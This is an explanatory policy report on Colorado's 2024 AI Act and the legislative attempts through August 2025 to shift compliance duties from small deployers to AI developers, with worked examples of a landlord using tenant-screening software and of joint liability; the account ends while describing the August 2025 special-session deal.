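# Colorado's 2024 promise to shift AI Act duties from small businesses to developers, and what came of it

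## The 2024 act and the promise to revise it

On May 17, 2024, Colorado became the first US state to enact a broad law on artificial intelligence that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 act) put duties on both the businesses that build such systems and the businesses that use them, starting on February 1, 2026. On June 13, 2024, Governor Jared Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, one of the bill's main sponsors, published a letter promising to revise the act, in part by focusing regulation on the developers of high-risk systems rather than on smaller companies that use AI in third-party software.

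Lawmakers first delayed the start date to June 30, 2026, and then replaced the act with a bill that Polis signed on May 14, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the replacement, applies from January 1, 2027. It drops duties for developers as well as users, so it reduced the burden more than it shifted it to developers.

### Duties of developers and deployers

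Much of the later dispute was about who counts as a developer and who counts as a deployer. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines a developer as anyone doing business in the state who builds an AI system, or who deliberately changes one in a way that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. It defines a deployer as anyone doing business there who uses a high-risk system. Neither definition depends on a company's size, and one company can be both.

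A system is high-risk if it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. A decision is consequential if it has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, employment, a financial or lending service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or a legal service. The bar for a "substantial factor" is fairly low, since the system's output only has to assist in the decision and be capable of changing the outcome. A tenant score that a human glances at before turning someone down would probably qualify. Spreadsheets and spell-checkers are not high-risk unless somebody uses them to make, or substantially shape, such a decision.

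The act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning the use of AI that results in unlawful differential treatment of a protected group or an unlawful differential impact on it. The two sides' duties compare as follows.

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | Reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination from the system's intended and contracted uses | Reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination |
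| Documents | Give deployers a summary of the training data, the known limits and risks, the results of bias evaluation, instructions for use and monitoring, and whatever else they need for an impact assessment | Run a risk management program; complete an impact assessment at the start, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification; review each system yearly for discrimination |
| Public statement | List the types of high-risk system on offer and explain how the company manages discrimination risks | The same for systems in use, plus a detailed account of the information the company collects |
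| Reports to the attorney general | Disclose discrimination risks within 90 days of finding, or hearing credibly from a deployer, that the system has caused discrimination; tell known deployers too | Report discrimination within 90 days of discovering it |
| People affected | No duties tied to individual decisions | Notice before the decision; after an adverse one, the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible |

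Both sides also had to make sure consumers knew when they were dealing with an AI system, unless it was obvious. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A business that met its listed duties had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so to win a case the attorney general would have to show that the business had been careless despite meeting them.

Lawyers disagreed about whether developers or deployers had the heavier duties. DLA Piper's *Colorado enacts first-in-the-nation comprehensive AI guardrails* (2024) described the deployers' requirements as lighter. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) concluded the opposite in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, and the text of the act supports them. Developers mostly had to write documentation and hand it over, while deployers had to run a continuing program and answer to every applicant.

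Rice and colleagues trace this division to privacy law, which puts fewer duties on a company that processes data for someone else than on the company that decides what to do with it. Developers rarely deal with the people affected and can't fully control how customers use the product. Industry made a similar argument against the reporting duty, saying developers are badly placed to discover discrimination by their customers. These limits are an obstacle to any plan for moving the burden to developers. A vendor can test a screening tool for bias before selling it, but the landlord knows which applicants were turned away and why, and only the landlord can reverse the decision.

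### The exemption for small deployers

The act already spared some small businesses the heaviest paperwork. Section 6-1-1703(6) set conditions that a deployer had to meet when it began using a system and at all times while it went on using it:

- The business had fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees, a count in which two half-time workers make one.
- It did not train the system on its own data. If the system kept learning after delivery, it had to learn from data that came from elsewhere.
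- It used the system for the purposes that the developer had disclosed as intended.
- It made available to consumers any impact assessment that the developer had completed and supplied, if that assessment held substantially the same information as the one the deployer would otherwise have written.

The last condition left a gap, because the act required developers to supply the material for an impact assessment but not to complete one. If a developer sent only technical summaries, the small deployer had no assessment to pass on. The natural reading is that the exemption still applied, in which case nobody would have assessed that use of the tool.

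A deployer that met the conditions was exempt from subsections 2, 3 and 5, which required a risk management program, impact assessments and a yearly review, and a website statement. It still had to use reasonable care, provide the notices, reasons, and opportunities for correction and appeal required by subsection 4, and make the report to the attorney general required by subsection 7.

Suppose two landlords, one with 30 full-time employees and one with 60, license the same tenant-screening tool, which scores applicants and recommends whom to accept. Neither landlord uses its own records to train the tool, and both use it as the vendor intended.

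| Duty under the 2024 act | 30 employees | 60 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Yes |
| Tell applicants beforehand that the tool is in use and what it is for | Yes | Yes |
| Give rejected applicants the main reasons, including the tool's part in the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Let them correct wrong data and appeal | Yes | Yes |
| Report any discrimination it discovers | Yes | Yes |
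| Make the vendor's impact assessment available to applicants | Yes, if the vendor supplied one | No |
| Run a risk management program | No | Yes |
| Complete and update its own impact assessment | No | Yes |
| Review the tool every year for discrimination | No | Yes |
| Publish a website statement | No | Yes |

So the smaller landlord still had nearly all the duties that an applicant would notice, but was exempt from the internal work. It could easily lose that exemption by feeding its own eviction records into the tool to improve the scores, using the tool to choose maintenance staff, or hiring 20 more people. The larger landlord had one way to reduce its work. The act let a contracted third party complete the impact assessment, so the landlord could have paid the vendor to write it, though presumably the landlord would still have had to answer for the result.

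Counting employees is a crude measure of risk, because a landlord with 30 staff may screen thousands of people. Rice and colleagues point to a California bill of the same year, AB 2930, which would have excused deployers from impact assessments only if they had fewer than 25 employees and their tools affected fewer than 1,000 people a year. The Colorado exemption came from a Connecticut bill by State Senator James Maroney, who said it was meant to help small firms with limited resources that often buy off-the-shelf products such as hiring tools. Federal regulators had been less lenient about relying on such products. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using off-the-shelf AI without adequate testing or monitoring.

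### How the letter came about

Polis had doubts about the bill from the start, and his administration had wanted Rodriguez to turn it into a task force, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Weiser's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few guardrails. Rodriguez pressed on even after Connecticut's governor threatened to veto the sister bill, and the Colorado bill passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22.

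In a statement to lawmakers on the day he signed the act, Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" for all developers and deployers, "with narrow exceptions for small deployers", as Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* quotes it. He thus raised the issue of small deployers a month before the letter. According to DLA Piper, he also objected in the statement that anti-discrimination law usually prohibits discriminatory conduct, while this act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. He asked lawmakers and affected groups to "fine tune" the act before it took effect.

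Business groups had asked for a veto and kept up the pressure. Trade associations told Polis in a joint letter of May 24 that the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns remained unaddressed (AFSA, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns*, 2024). A protest by about 200 technology executives and venture capitalists got results, and state officials began discussing changes in early June after hearing from them. According to The Colorado Sun (2024), the group included Bryan Leach of the consumer app company Ibotta, Kent Thiry, formerly of the dialysis company DaVita, and the investors Brad Feld and David Cohen, who had founded the startup accelerator Techstars with Polis.

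The letter of June 13 had five points. Its signers said they would narrow the definition of AI systems to the most high-risk, in line with federal measures and with other states that have large technology sectors. They would shift from "proactive disclosure" to ordinary enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after the fact. They would clarify that consumers' right of appeal was to the attorney general, and that consumers could also take alleged discrimination to the Colorado Civil Rights Commission. They would consider other ways to make the state welcoming to new technology, especially for early-stage companies. They would also work on "focusing regulation on the developers of these high risk systems", rather than on smaller companies that deploy AI within third-party software in the ordinary course of business.

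### What the promise committed anyone to

Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez said they would revise the act, alongside the work of a legislative task force, and would "focus on improvements" in the five areas. They attached no bill text and named no new duties for developers. They also did not say how small a "smaller company" had to be, so the 60-person landlord could not tell whether the promise covered it. The three officials could not bind the legislature, which was not due to meet again until January 2025.

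The other points matter as much as the one about developers, because several of them would have reduced developers' own duties. A narrower definition would take some products, and their makers, out of the act entirely. Less advance disclosure could end the developer's public statement and perhaps its 90-day reports. The point about appeals is a real change, though it looks like a clarification. Under the act as signed, a rejected tenant could appeal to the landlord and get a human to review the decision. Under the letter's version, the tenant would complain to a state office instead, and no deployer, large or small, would have to handle appeals.

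A "shift" from small businesses to developers could therefore mean two things. It could mean only relief, where small deployers owe less and developers owe the same as before, or less. The 60-person landlord would stop writing impact assessments, and no one would have to write them instead. It could also mean a transfer, where developers take on work that small deployers stop doing. The vendor would then have to assess the tool once and give the result to every customer, which would also close the gap in the old exemption.

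The wording fits either reading. "Rather than" suggests a transfer, but the surrounding points lean towards relief, as does the three officials' stated reason for acting, the cost to home-grown businesses. Many of those businesses were developers themselves. Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law* recalls earlier testimony by Eli Wood, founder of the small software company Black Flag Design, which builds on open-source AI models. Wood feared that the state would penalize small companies for bias inherited from someone else's model, and wanted the law aimed at the large corporations that make generative models. The letter conflated helping small businesses with helping deployers. Shifting duties to "developers" as the act defined them could have made things worse for a company like Wood's, since the 50-employee exemption covered only deployers.

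There was also confusion, according to The Colorado Sun, over whether a local company using something like ChatGPT would have to reassess its compliance each time OpenAI changed the product. Under the act, a deployer outside the exemption would owe a new assessment if it used the system for consequential decisions and the change created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. But the deployer would have to learn of that risk from the vendor. This is about the strongest argument for shifting duties to developers, since the vendor made the change and is the one able to test it.

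The first reactions differed widely. Dan Caruso, an investor who founded the telecom company Zayo and signed the executives' letter, called the officials' reply "the first step of the process" and hoped to help prepare amendments for the 2025 session. He told The Colorado Sun that a grocery store using AI at checkout could face new reporting requirements even though it had no part in making the AI. That example is legally weak, because scanning and totaling groceries involves no decision about anyone's job, credit or housing. At most, the store would have had to tell shoppers that they were dealing with an AI system. Still, the example shows how investors understood the act, and Caruso worried more that they would take their money to other states.

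Matt Scherer, senior policy counsel at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, said that the proposed changes would "completely neuter the law" and that labor and consumer groups would strongly oppose them. He also objected that the officials had announced their direction before the task force, which included those groups, had met. When Polis signed the act in May, Scherer had already told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the act's small-business exemption was "way too broad".

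"Neuter" is a fair word for the combined effect of the disclosure and appeal points. Without advance disclosure or an appeal to the company that made the decision, a rejected applicant might never learn that an AI system was involved, and the attorney general would have to find out about discrimination some other way. The developer point is harder to judge. If it only relieved small businesses of duties, it would have widened an exemption that Scherer already thought too generous, but if it moved those duties to developers, applicants might have been better protected than under the act.

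## Negotiations and the failed bill, June 2024 to May 2025

The job of turning the promise into law went first to the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, which the Colorado General Assembly (2024) had created by converting an older task force on facial recognition. Rodriguez chaired it, and Representative Brianna Titone, a House sponsor of the 2024 act, was vice chair. Its 26 members included Scherer, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, and Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the labor federation Colorado AFL-CIO. Several members represented the technology industry, including Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association.

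The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. It heard presentations from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, smaller Colorado firms, the American Civil Liberties Union and the attorney general's office. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) then sorted the proposed changes by how close they were to agreement.

| Prospect of agreement | Examples |
|---|---|
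| Apparent consensus | A "handful" of minor changes, none of them named |
| Achievable with more time | The documents that developers give deployers; the timing of impact assessments; the definition of a consequential decision |
| Dependent on a wider bargain | The definition of algorithmic discrimination; reports to the attorney general; deployers' risk management programs |
| Firm disagreement | The small-business exemption; the duty of reasonable care; the right of appeal; trade secrets |

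The division of duties between developers and deployers appeared in several places. Members thought they could agree on which documents developers should hand over, but not on what either side had to do to prevent discrimination. None of the examples was a proposal to move impact assessments from deployers to developers, which would have been the most straightforward way to keep the promise.

Members disagreed about whether to keep, shrink or expand the 50-employee exemption. According to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*, some members at the last meeting wanted to extend it to developers, while others warned that this would weaken accountability. One member suggested exempting nobody and setting requirements in tiers by company size. Titone thought size was the wrong measure, citing Pied Piper, the fictional startup in the television comedy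 *Silicon Valley*, which has a tiny staff and millions of users.

### Who should carry the burden

Developers argued that they cannot see how a product is used once they sell it. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, had made this case to a Senate committee in April 2024, while the act was still a bill. BSA (2024) wrote that a developer can describe its training data, but the customer knows how the tool is used, how far a human checks its output and who has complained. BSA also opposed making a developer warn all its customers when one of them had discriminated, since one customer's misuse does not make the others' use discriminatory.

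A landlord can cause discrimination by setting an unfair cutoff score, but a fault in the scoring model affects every customer who buys it. Developers also often know how their products will be used. A company that sells tenant-screening software, for example, knows that landlords will screen tenants with it. For this reason, Weiser (2025) argued in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* that impact assessments should be the responsibility of developers who build products for "expected use cases that could give rise to discrimination". BSA itself recommended that both developers and deployers carry out impact assessments, so it presumably thought developers could do them.

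Weiser also argued on behalf of businesses that only use AI. More and more ordinary software contains AI, so a law on it reaches companies that do not think of themselves as technology companies. These businesses cannot look inside a vendor's model, and Weiser described them as unprepared for assessments that can be costly. He suggested that, as a first step, they might only have to disclose that they use AI in consequential decisions. He also had a practical motive, because policing every deployer would have created a "massive enforcement challenge" for the attorney general's office.

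The best answer is that the 2024 act did not require a landlord to analyze the model's inner workings. An impact assessment had to cover only what the deployer reasonably knew or could obtain, and the vendor had to supply much of the material. A landlord can also compare the tool's recommendations with its own applicants to see who keeps getting turned down, without access to the code. The cost is harder to dismiss, though Weiser gave no figure for it. The answer also depends on vendors sharing what they know, and the act allowed them to withhold trade secrets.

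Consumer and labor groups focused on the people affected by decisions made with AI. On their view, an exemption for small employers and landlords leaves applicants unprotected against the businesses that make those decisions. An applicant deals with the landlord or employer, never with the vendor, and loses the home or job regardless of how many people the business employs. In testimony filed on the same day as BSA's letter, the Center for Democracy and Technology said that people often don't know AI is evaluating them, much less how. It wanted companies to disclose each system they used on a person, what data went into it and how the system used that data, and to explain adverse decisions.

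But the exemption left the notices, reasons and appeals in place, and a risk assessment written by a 30-person landlord about software it barely understands may not protect anyone. Ordinary anti-discrimination law also applied to small businesses with or without the exemption. The consumer groups' case seems strong on notices, because people can't use their existing rights against a system they don't know about, but weaker on requiring every small business to write its own assessment. A vendor's assessment, combined with a duty on the landlord to tell applicants what happened, would have met much of both sides' concerns.

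### What industry asked for

Neither of the main industry drafts proposed that arrangement. *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), from the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, is dated December 20, the day the three groups presented to the task force. It would have limited developers' responsibility to "known" risks by deleting the words "reasonably foreseeable". Under the proposals, a company that followed the statute would have been "deemed" to have used reasonable care, whereas the act let the attorney general argue otherwise. Developers would also have given deployers less documentation, so the businesses in Weiser's example would have known even less about what they had bought.

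The three groups also wanted to replace the appeal to the deployer with a chance to complain to the attorney general, as the June 2024 letter had promised. They asked for 90 days to fix violations before the attorney general could sue, and for a start date of February 2027. They proposed no change to the 50-employee exemption.

BSA submitted its draft as a marked-up copy of the Colorado General Assembly's act. It also kept the 50-employee exemption, the notices and the appeals, and focused on which systems the law would cover. The act covered a system whose output was "capable of altering" a decision, while BSA's version required that the output "alters" it. The difference matters because showing that a score altered a landlord's decision requires knowing what the landlord would have done without it. The Center for Democracy and Technology had asked in April 2024 for a definition covering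 any use of AI that *could* alter the outcome, and the final act largely adopted one.

BSA would also have limited high-risk systems to those "specifically designed" or substantially modified for consequential decisions. The Center had objected to very similar wording in the original bill, arguing that a vendor could avoid coverage by printing a disclaimer in its marketing materials.

One of BSA's proposals would have helped small businesses by making a deployer responsible only for the risk it introduced and for information it held or controlled. The 60-person landlord would not have been responsible for bias the vendor built in, but it would still have had to write an impact assessment. Developers would not have taken over that work. Like the other groups, BSA also wanted to end developers' duty to report discrimination to the attorney general without being asked.

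### Senate Bill 25-318

Rodriguez and Titone introduced their bill on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) would have raised the limit for the small-deployer exemption from 50 employees to 500 worldwide, starting in January 2027. The limit would then have fallen to 250 in April 2028 and settled at 100 a year later. Companies in the same corporate group would have had to count their employees together if one of them supplied or paid for the system.

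The 60-person landlord would therefore have been exempt at every stage. It would have needed no risk management program or website statement. It also would no longer have had to let applicants correct their data or appeal, which the 2024 act required of even the smallest landlords. But the bill appears to have removed impact assessments from the list of duties that small deployers could skip, although its section on assessments still referred to the exemption.

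The bill would have given employers a much broader exemption. A business that used AI only to recruit outside candidates, in the way the vendor intended, would have been exempt from almost all of the deployers' duties, including notices, as long as it passed on any suitable assessment the vendor had supplied. The exemption would have covered employers of any size until March 2027. The limit would then have been 500 employees, later 250, and finally 15 from April 2030.

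The bill would have given developers an exemption based on size for the first time. The exemption was for companies that had raised less than $10 million from outside investors, had less than $5 million in annual revenue and had been in business for under five years. Their systems could make no more than 10,000 consequential decisions a year, and that cap would have fallen to 2,500 before the exemption expired in 2030. These companies could have skipped the public statement and much of the technical documentation, so a small landlord buying from a startup would have received less information than one buying from a large vendor.

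The bill's effect on each side was roughly as follows.

| Change | Developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal the duty of reasonable care | Lighter | Lighter |
| Repeal the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general | Lighter | Lighter |
| Free developers who rule out consequential decisions in their contracts | Lighter | Heavier |
| Add subjects to impact assessments, but drop the reassessment after each major modification | Little change | Longer assessments, less often |
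| Require programs, assessments, corrections and appeals only where no human is meaningfully involved | No change | Lighter |
| Require more detailed notices to consumers | Little change | Heavier |
| Keep records for longer and explain any withheld information | Heavier | Heavier |

The bill's contract rule would have undermined the promise most. A developer could have avoided all but one of its duties by stating in its contracts and terms of service that the system was not designed for consequential decisions and that customers must not use it for them. The Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025) explains that a customer who did so anyway would bear any liability. Because vendors write the contracts and small businesses rarely negotiate them, the rule would have moved the burden from developers to deployers, though it is defensible where a landlord misuses a general chatbot.

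A separate exemption covered developers who release their models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's output) for anyone to use. A company that modified such a model for consequential decisions could still count as a developer. A small firm like Eli Wood's could therefore have had duties that the original model's developer did not, nearly the opposite of what Wood had asked for.

Deployers would still have had to write impact assessments, which would have covered accessibility, labor law, privacy and unfair trade practices as well as discrimination. But they would not have needed a new assessment each time a vendor significantly changed its product, a requirement that had worried local users of ChatGPT. A deployer could have avoided assessments altogether if a person gave the system's output real consideration and had the power to change the decision.

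The notices were the consumer groups' main gain. Before a decision, a deployer would have had to name the system and its developer, and explain which personal traits the system evaluated, how it evaluated them, and why they were relevant. After an adverse decision, it would have had 30 days to give the main reasons and the sources of the data that had counted against the person. A deployer that couldn't provide accurate notices couldn't have used the system, which would have given deployers a reason to demand information from vendors. But the bill would have made appeals rare by ruling them out where one person's success necessarily meant another's rejection. Nine people turned down for a single vacant apartment, for example, could not have appealed.

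### The hearing and the failed delay

Nobody testified in favor of the bill when the Senate's business committee considered it on May 5. *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (Colorado Senate Committee on Business, Labor, & Technology, 2025) lists the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce as opposed. TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association wanted amendments, and the AFL-CIO was neutral. In written testimony, Weiser called the bill "inadequate".

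Forseth told the committee that industry had been given "90% of what they wanted" but could not agree on a position, The Colorado Sun reported. The figure is high, but the bill did repeal the duty of care and the duty to report discrimination, and it tied the definition of discrimination to existing law, as the technology groups had asked. The groups had also wanted 90 days to fix violations, but the bill offered a defense only to companies that fixed an inadvertent violation within seven days of discovering it, and only if the violation affected fewer than 1,000 people. Seth Sternberg, a task force member and chief executive of the technology firm Honor, called the bill "a last minute, poorly executed patch".

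Jenifer Waller, president of the bankers' association, complained more specifically that banks would have to notify a customer each time they blocked a payment for suspected fraud. The bill exempted anti-fraud tools unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and those included decisions about banking services. Waller's reading was at least plausible, and with a week left to pass the bill, there was little time to settle the question.

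Rodriguez asked Saunders whether the bill was an improvement on the act. Saunders replied that if her board had thought so, the association would have sought amendments instead of opposing the bill. The committee rejected an amendment from Senator Mark Baisley 4 to 3, then voted 5 to 2 for Rodriguez's own motion to kill the bill. According to TSS Colorado's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*, Rodriguez had realized a couple of weeks earlier that the bill "wasn't reaching a consensus", but had introduced it in hope of a late breakthrough.

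By then the three signers of the June 2024 letter no longer agreed. In that letter, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) had said they were open to delaying the act so that Colorado could align its rules with those of other states. But governors had vetoed similar bills in California and Virginia, and Connecticut's bill had stalled, so there was now little to align with. In his testimony, Weiser asked for a one-year delay. Later that day he and Polis, joined by Denver's mayor and three members of Congress, asked lawmakers in a letter to postpone the act until January 2027, but Rodriguez did not sign. The bill as introduced would also have postponed most duties until January 2027, but Rodriguez had planned to amend it at the hearing so that the law would take effect on April 14, 2026, about ten weeks later than scheduled.

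They had also disagreed about the promise itself. Weiser wanted to move assessments to developers and exempt startups, while Rodriguez's bill left assessments with deployers.

The request for a delay came too late to revive the bill. The Senate had moved on to other business and the House had finished for the day, though two days of the session remained. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025) reported that lawmakers went home without agreeing to a delay. The act was still due to take effect on February 1, 2026, and the next regular session would open on January 14, leaving less than three weeks to change it.

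Industry began asking for a special session instead. In a May 19 letter to Polis, the Consumer Technology Association requested one to delay the act until 2027 (CTA, 2025). The group also wrote that it strongly agreed with Polis's recent support for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a position that went well beyond revising the act.

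## The August 2025 special session

On August 6, 2025, Polis called lawmakers back for a special session starting on August 21. Federal tax changes that President Trump signed in July had left the state budget $783 million short. Most of the agenda was about closing that gap, but Polis also included the 2024 act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Special Session Planning* (2025) reproduces his order, in which he wrote that the act would cost state agencies "near $5 million annually" and impose high costs on local governments and businesses. He also mentioned the June 2024 letter and wrote that the promised changes "haven't happened yet and time is running short". But the order asked only for lower costs, simpler requirements and perhaps more time, and did not ask lawmakers to shift any work to developers.

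The $5 million was less than 1% of the shortfall, and the estimate was uncertain. Legislative staff had assigned the agencies no costs in 2024 because most state systems applied rules programmed by people, which the act did not clearly cover. Since then, software companies had added generative AI to many ordinary products. According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1009* (2025), agencies disagreed about which of their systems the act covered. The state's Office of Information Technology estimated that it would need $5.4 million and 33 full-time staff a year, and the courts $839,000, even under a bill that narrowed the act. The courts had earlier asked for seven positions because their software gives people on probation a risk score, but the legislature's budget committee gave them half a position.

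So the state, as a deployer, had the same complaint that Weiser had made on behalf of small businesses, that AI had been added to software they already used. Timing was a better reason for urgency, since the next regular session would open so close to the law's start date. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Gov. Polis Orders Legislature Back to Change AI Law* (2025) reported that Polis wanted the matter settled "sooner rather than later". Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun, "We shouldn't be focusing on this in special session." He would have preferred to negotiate over the summer and have a bill ready for January.

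### The competing bills

Lawmakers introduced four bills on the act. Baisley's would have repealed it, but a committee killed that bill on the first day. Representative Weinberg's bill was the only one with an exemption based on size, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue. It would also have limited the act to decisions about employment and public safety, which would have exempted landlords of any size. Neither bill would have added duties for developers.

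The main contest was between two Colorado General Assembly bills, Rodriguez's *Senate Bill 25B-004* and a bipartisan alternative, *House Bill 25B-1008*. Representatives William Lindstedt and Michael Carter led the alternative in the House, and Senators Judy Amabile and Lisa Frizell sponsored it in the Senate. Both bills would have replaced the 2024 act and ended its requirements for impact assessments, risk management programs and appeals. As introduced, they would have required the following of the 30-person landlord and the vendor of its tenant-screening tool.

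| | SB25B-004 | HB25B-1008 |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord, before the decision | Name the system, its version and its developer, and explain at what stage the landlord will use it | Probably nothing for a tool that only scores applicants; if applicants deal with a chatbot that grants or denies housing, tell them so and name its developer |
| Landlord, after the decision | Within 30 days, list the kinds and sources of data used and the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the output; let applicants see and correct their data | Nothing |
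| Vendor | Give the landlord an analysis of the legal risks, the steps taken to reduce them, the intended uses and foreseeable misuses, and anything else the landlord needs to comply | If its product is a chatbot that could pass for a person, disclose on request that it is AI |
| Liability | Joint and several liability for violations of law that the landlord's use of the system facilitates | Liability for each under existing consumer-protection and anti-discrimination law |
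| Exemption for small businesses | None | None |
| Start date | February 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

SB25B-004 came closer to keeping the promise than any other bill of 2025. It would have ended deployers' duty to write impact assessments and required developers to analyze how their products might break the law and give that analysis to every customer. This would have fully shifted the duty to developers and closed the gap in the old exemption. Titone, who sponsored the bill with Rodriguez and Representative Jennifer Bacon, said developers "really have the ultimate responsibility for what their AI does", according to the Kiowa County Press.

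The smallest deployers, though, might have ended up with more work. The 30-person landlord was already exempt from impact assessments, so ending them would not have helped it. It would no longer have had to hear appeals, but it would have had to send every applicant, including those it accepted, a list of up to 20 characteristics. The 2024 act required reasons only after an adverse decision. The landlord could have had the vendor send the notices, but it would still have had to make sure they went out.

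Saunders, of the Colorado Technology Association, called the list "technically infeasible and especially burdensome to small businesses" at the first hearing, according to TSS Colorado's *Special session opens with legislators advancing competing AI bills* (2025). Two of Polis's officials also thought the disclosures were infeasible. The objection seems weak for a simple scoring formula, since the vendor knows how much each input counts, but more serious for a system that reads a whole application and produces a recommendation. Nina DiSalvo of Towards Justice, a workers' rights group, answered that transparency was impossible without such explanations.

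HB25B-1008 would have been much easier on small businesses, mainly because it would have required notices only for systems that communicate with the consumer. A rejected tenant might never have learned that a tool had scored the application. Frizell argued that businesses could comply with it and called Rodriguez's bill a "business killer", as quoted in MultiState's *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado's AI Law*. Opponents of HB25B-1008 at the hearing included labor groups and the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, whose Charles Brennan said the bill shielded big technology companies from accountability.

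Developers would still have faced some legal risk. The bill stated that designing or developing an AI system could be a basis for liability under anti-discrimination law, so a rejected tenant could have filed a complaint against the vendor as well as the landlord. It also required companies selling AI to public agencies to cover the agencies' costs if the product broke the rules. That protection applied only to government customers, so a small landlord would have had to negotiate it with the vendor.

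The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) estimated that Rodriguez's bill would cost the state at least $4.4 million in the first year and $7.1 million a year after that, more than Polis's figure for the act it was supposed to simplify. The bill's definition of a covered system was broader than the old one and took in at least 19 state systems. The Senate's business committee then let public bodies skip the list of characteristics if people could get the information through a public records request, but it gave small businesses no similar relief. Despite the change for public bodies, the legislature's budget analysts at JBC Staff (2025) calculated a slightly higher cost, partly because of new information from state departments.

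### Joint and several liability

The most important dispute was over who would pay when an AI system helped someone break the law. Colorado normally allocates damages by relative fault, so each defendant pays only its own share. SB25B-004 would have overridden that rule by imposing joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect the whole award from any one of those responsible.

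Suppose a court awards a rejected rental applicant $100,000 for discrimination. The court finds the vendor 70% at fault for a biased scoring model and the landlord 30% at fault for ignoring signs of the bias.

| | Joint and several liability | Allocation by relative fault |
|---|---|---|
| Most the tenant can collect from the vendor | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Most the tenant can collect from the landlord | $100,000 | $30,000 |
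| Most the tenant can collect in total | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| What the tenant gets if the vendor is bankrupt | $100,000, all from the landlord | $30,000 |

If the vendor is a large company, the rule could help the landlord. The tenant's lawyer would probably collect from the defendant with the most money, and the landlord would pay nothing unless the vendor sued the landlord for its $30,000 share. The rule would also have made the vendor liable for violations that might otherwise have been the landlord's alone, giving vendors a strong reason to test their products and monitor how customers used them.

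If the vendor is a startup that has gone out of business, the landlord could have to pay the whole $100,000 despite being responsible for only $30,000 of it. A landlord can ordinarily sue the vendor for the difference, but that right is worthless if the vendor has no assets. A solvent vendor could also pass its losses on to the landlord, because the bill did not forbid contracts in which customers promise to repay them, and a small business can rarely refuse such a clause.

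The bill also gave developers a defense that deployers did not have. A developer could escape joint liability by proving that the violation resulted from the deployer's misuse and that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent that misuse. It also had to show that it either could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse or had specifically forbidden it in its disclosures. If the landlord used the tenant-screening tool to choose maintenance staff, for example, a careful vendor could have left the landlord to pay alone. That seems fair, but the rule would have protected small businesses only as long as they used a product as the vendor intended.

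Small developers faced greater risk. Under the bill, anyone who adapted an existing system for use in decisions, or sold one, was a developer. The business committee's version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* exempted developers who release all the components of their systems for anyone to use and modify. But a firm like Eli Wood's that built a proprietary product on an open model could still have been liable for a customer's entire award, while the model's original maker was exempt. SB 25-318 had created a similar problem for such firms in the spring, though without the joint liability.

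### The deal of August 24

By the weekend, neither bill had a clear path to passage. Lindstedt and Carter's bill had already been reduced to a delay of the AI Act until October 1, 2026, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008* (2025). Rodriguez's bill had been stuck in the Senate Appropriations Committee since Thursday. To move it out of committee on Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez replaced a Democrat who seemed to oppose it and changed the committee's makeup from four Democrats and three Republicans to five and two. The committee then passed the bill 4 to 3, with Amabile voting no. Rodriguez also moved the start date to May 2026, an important concession to the technology industry, which had asked for more time.

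That night, leading Democrats told their colleagues that they had the framework of a deal. Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun, "There's no deal yet," and the text was not released, but the main terms came out afterward. According to Wilson's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*, the framework would have simplified the disclosures, let people correct information about themselves, and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. Rodriguez had also agreed to drop the list of 20 characteristics, according to Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*. Dropping the list would have removed the most burdensome part of the bill for a small landlord, although it was still unclear what share of any award the landlord might have had to pay.

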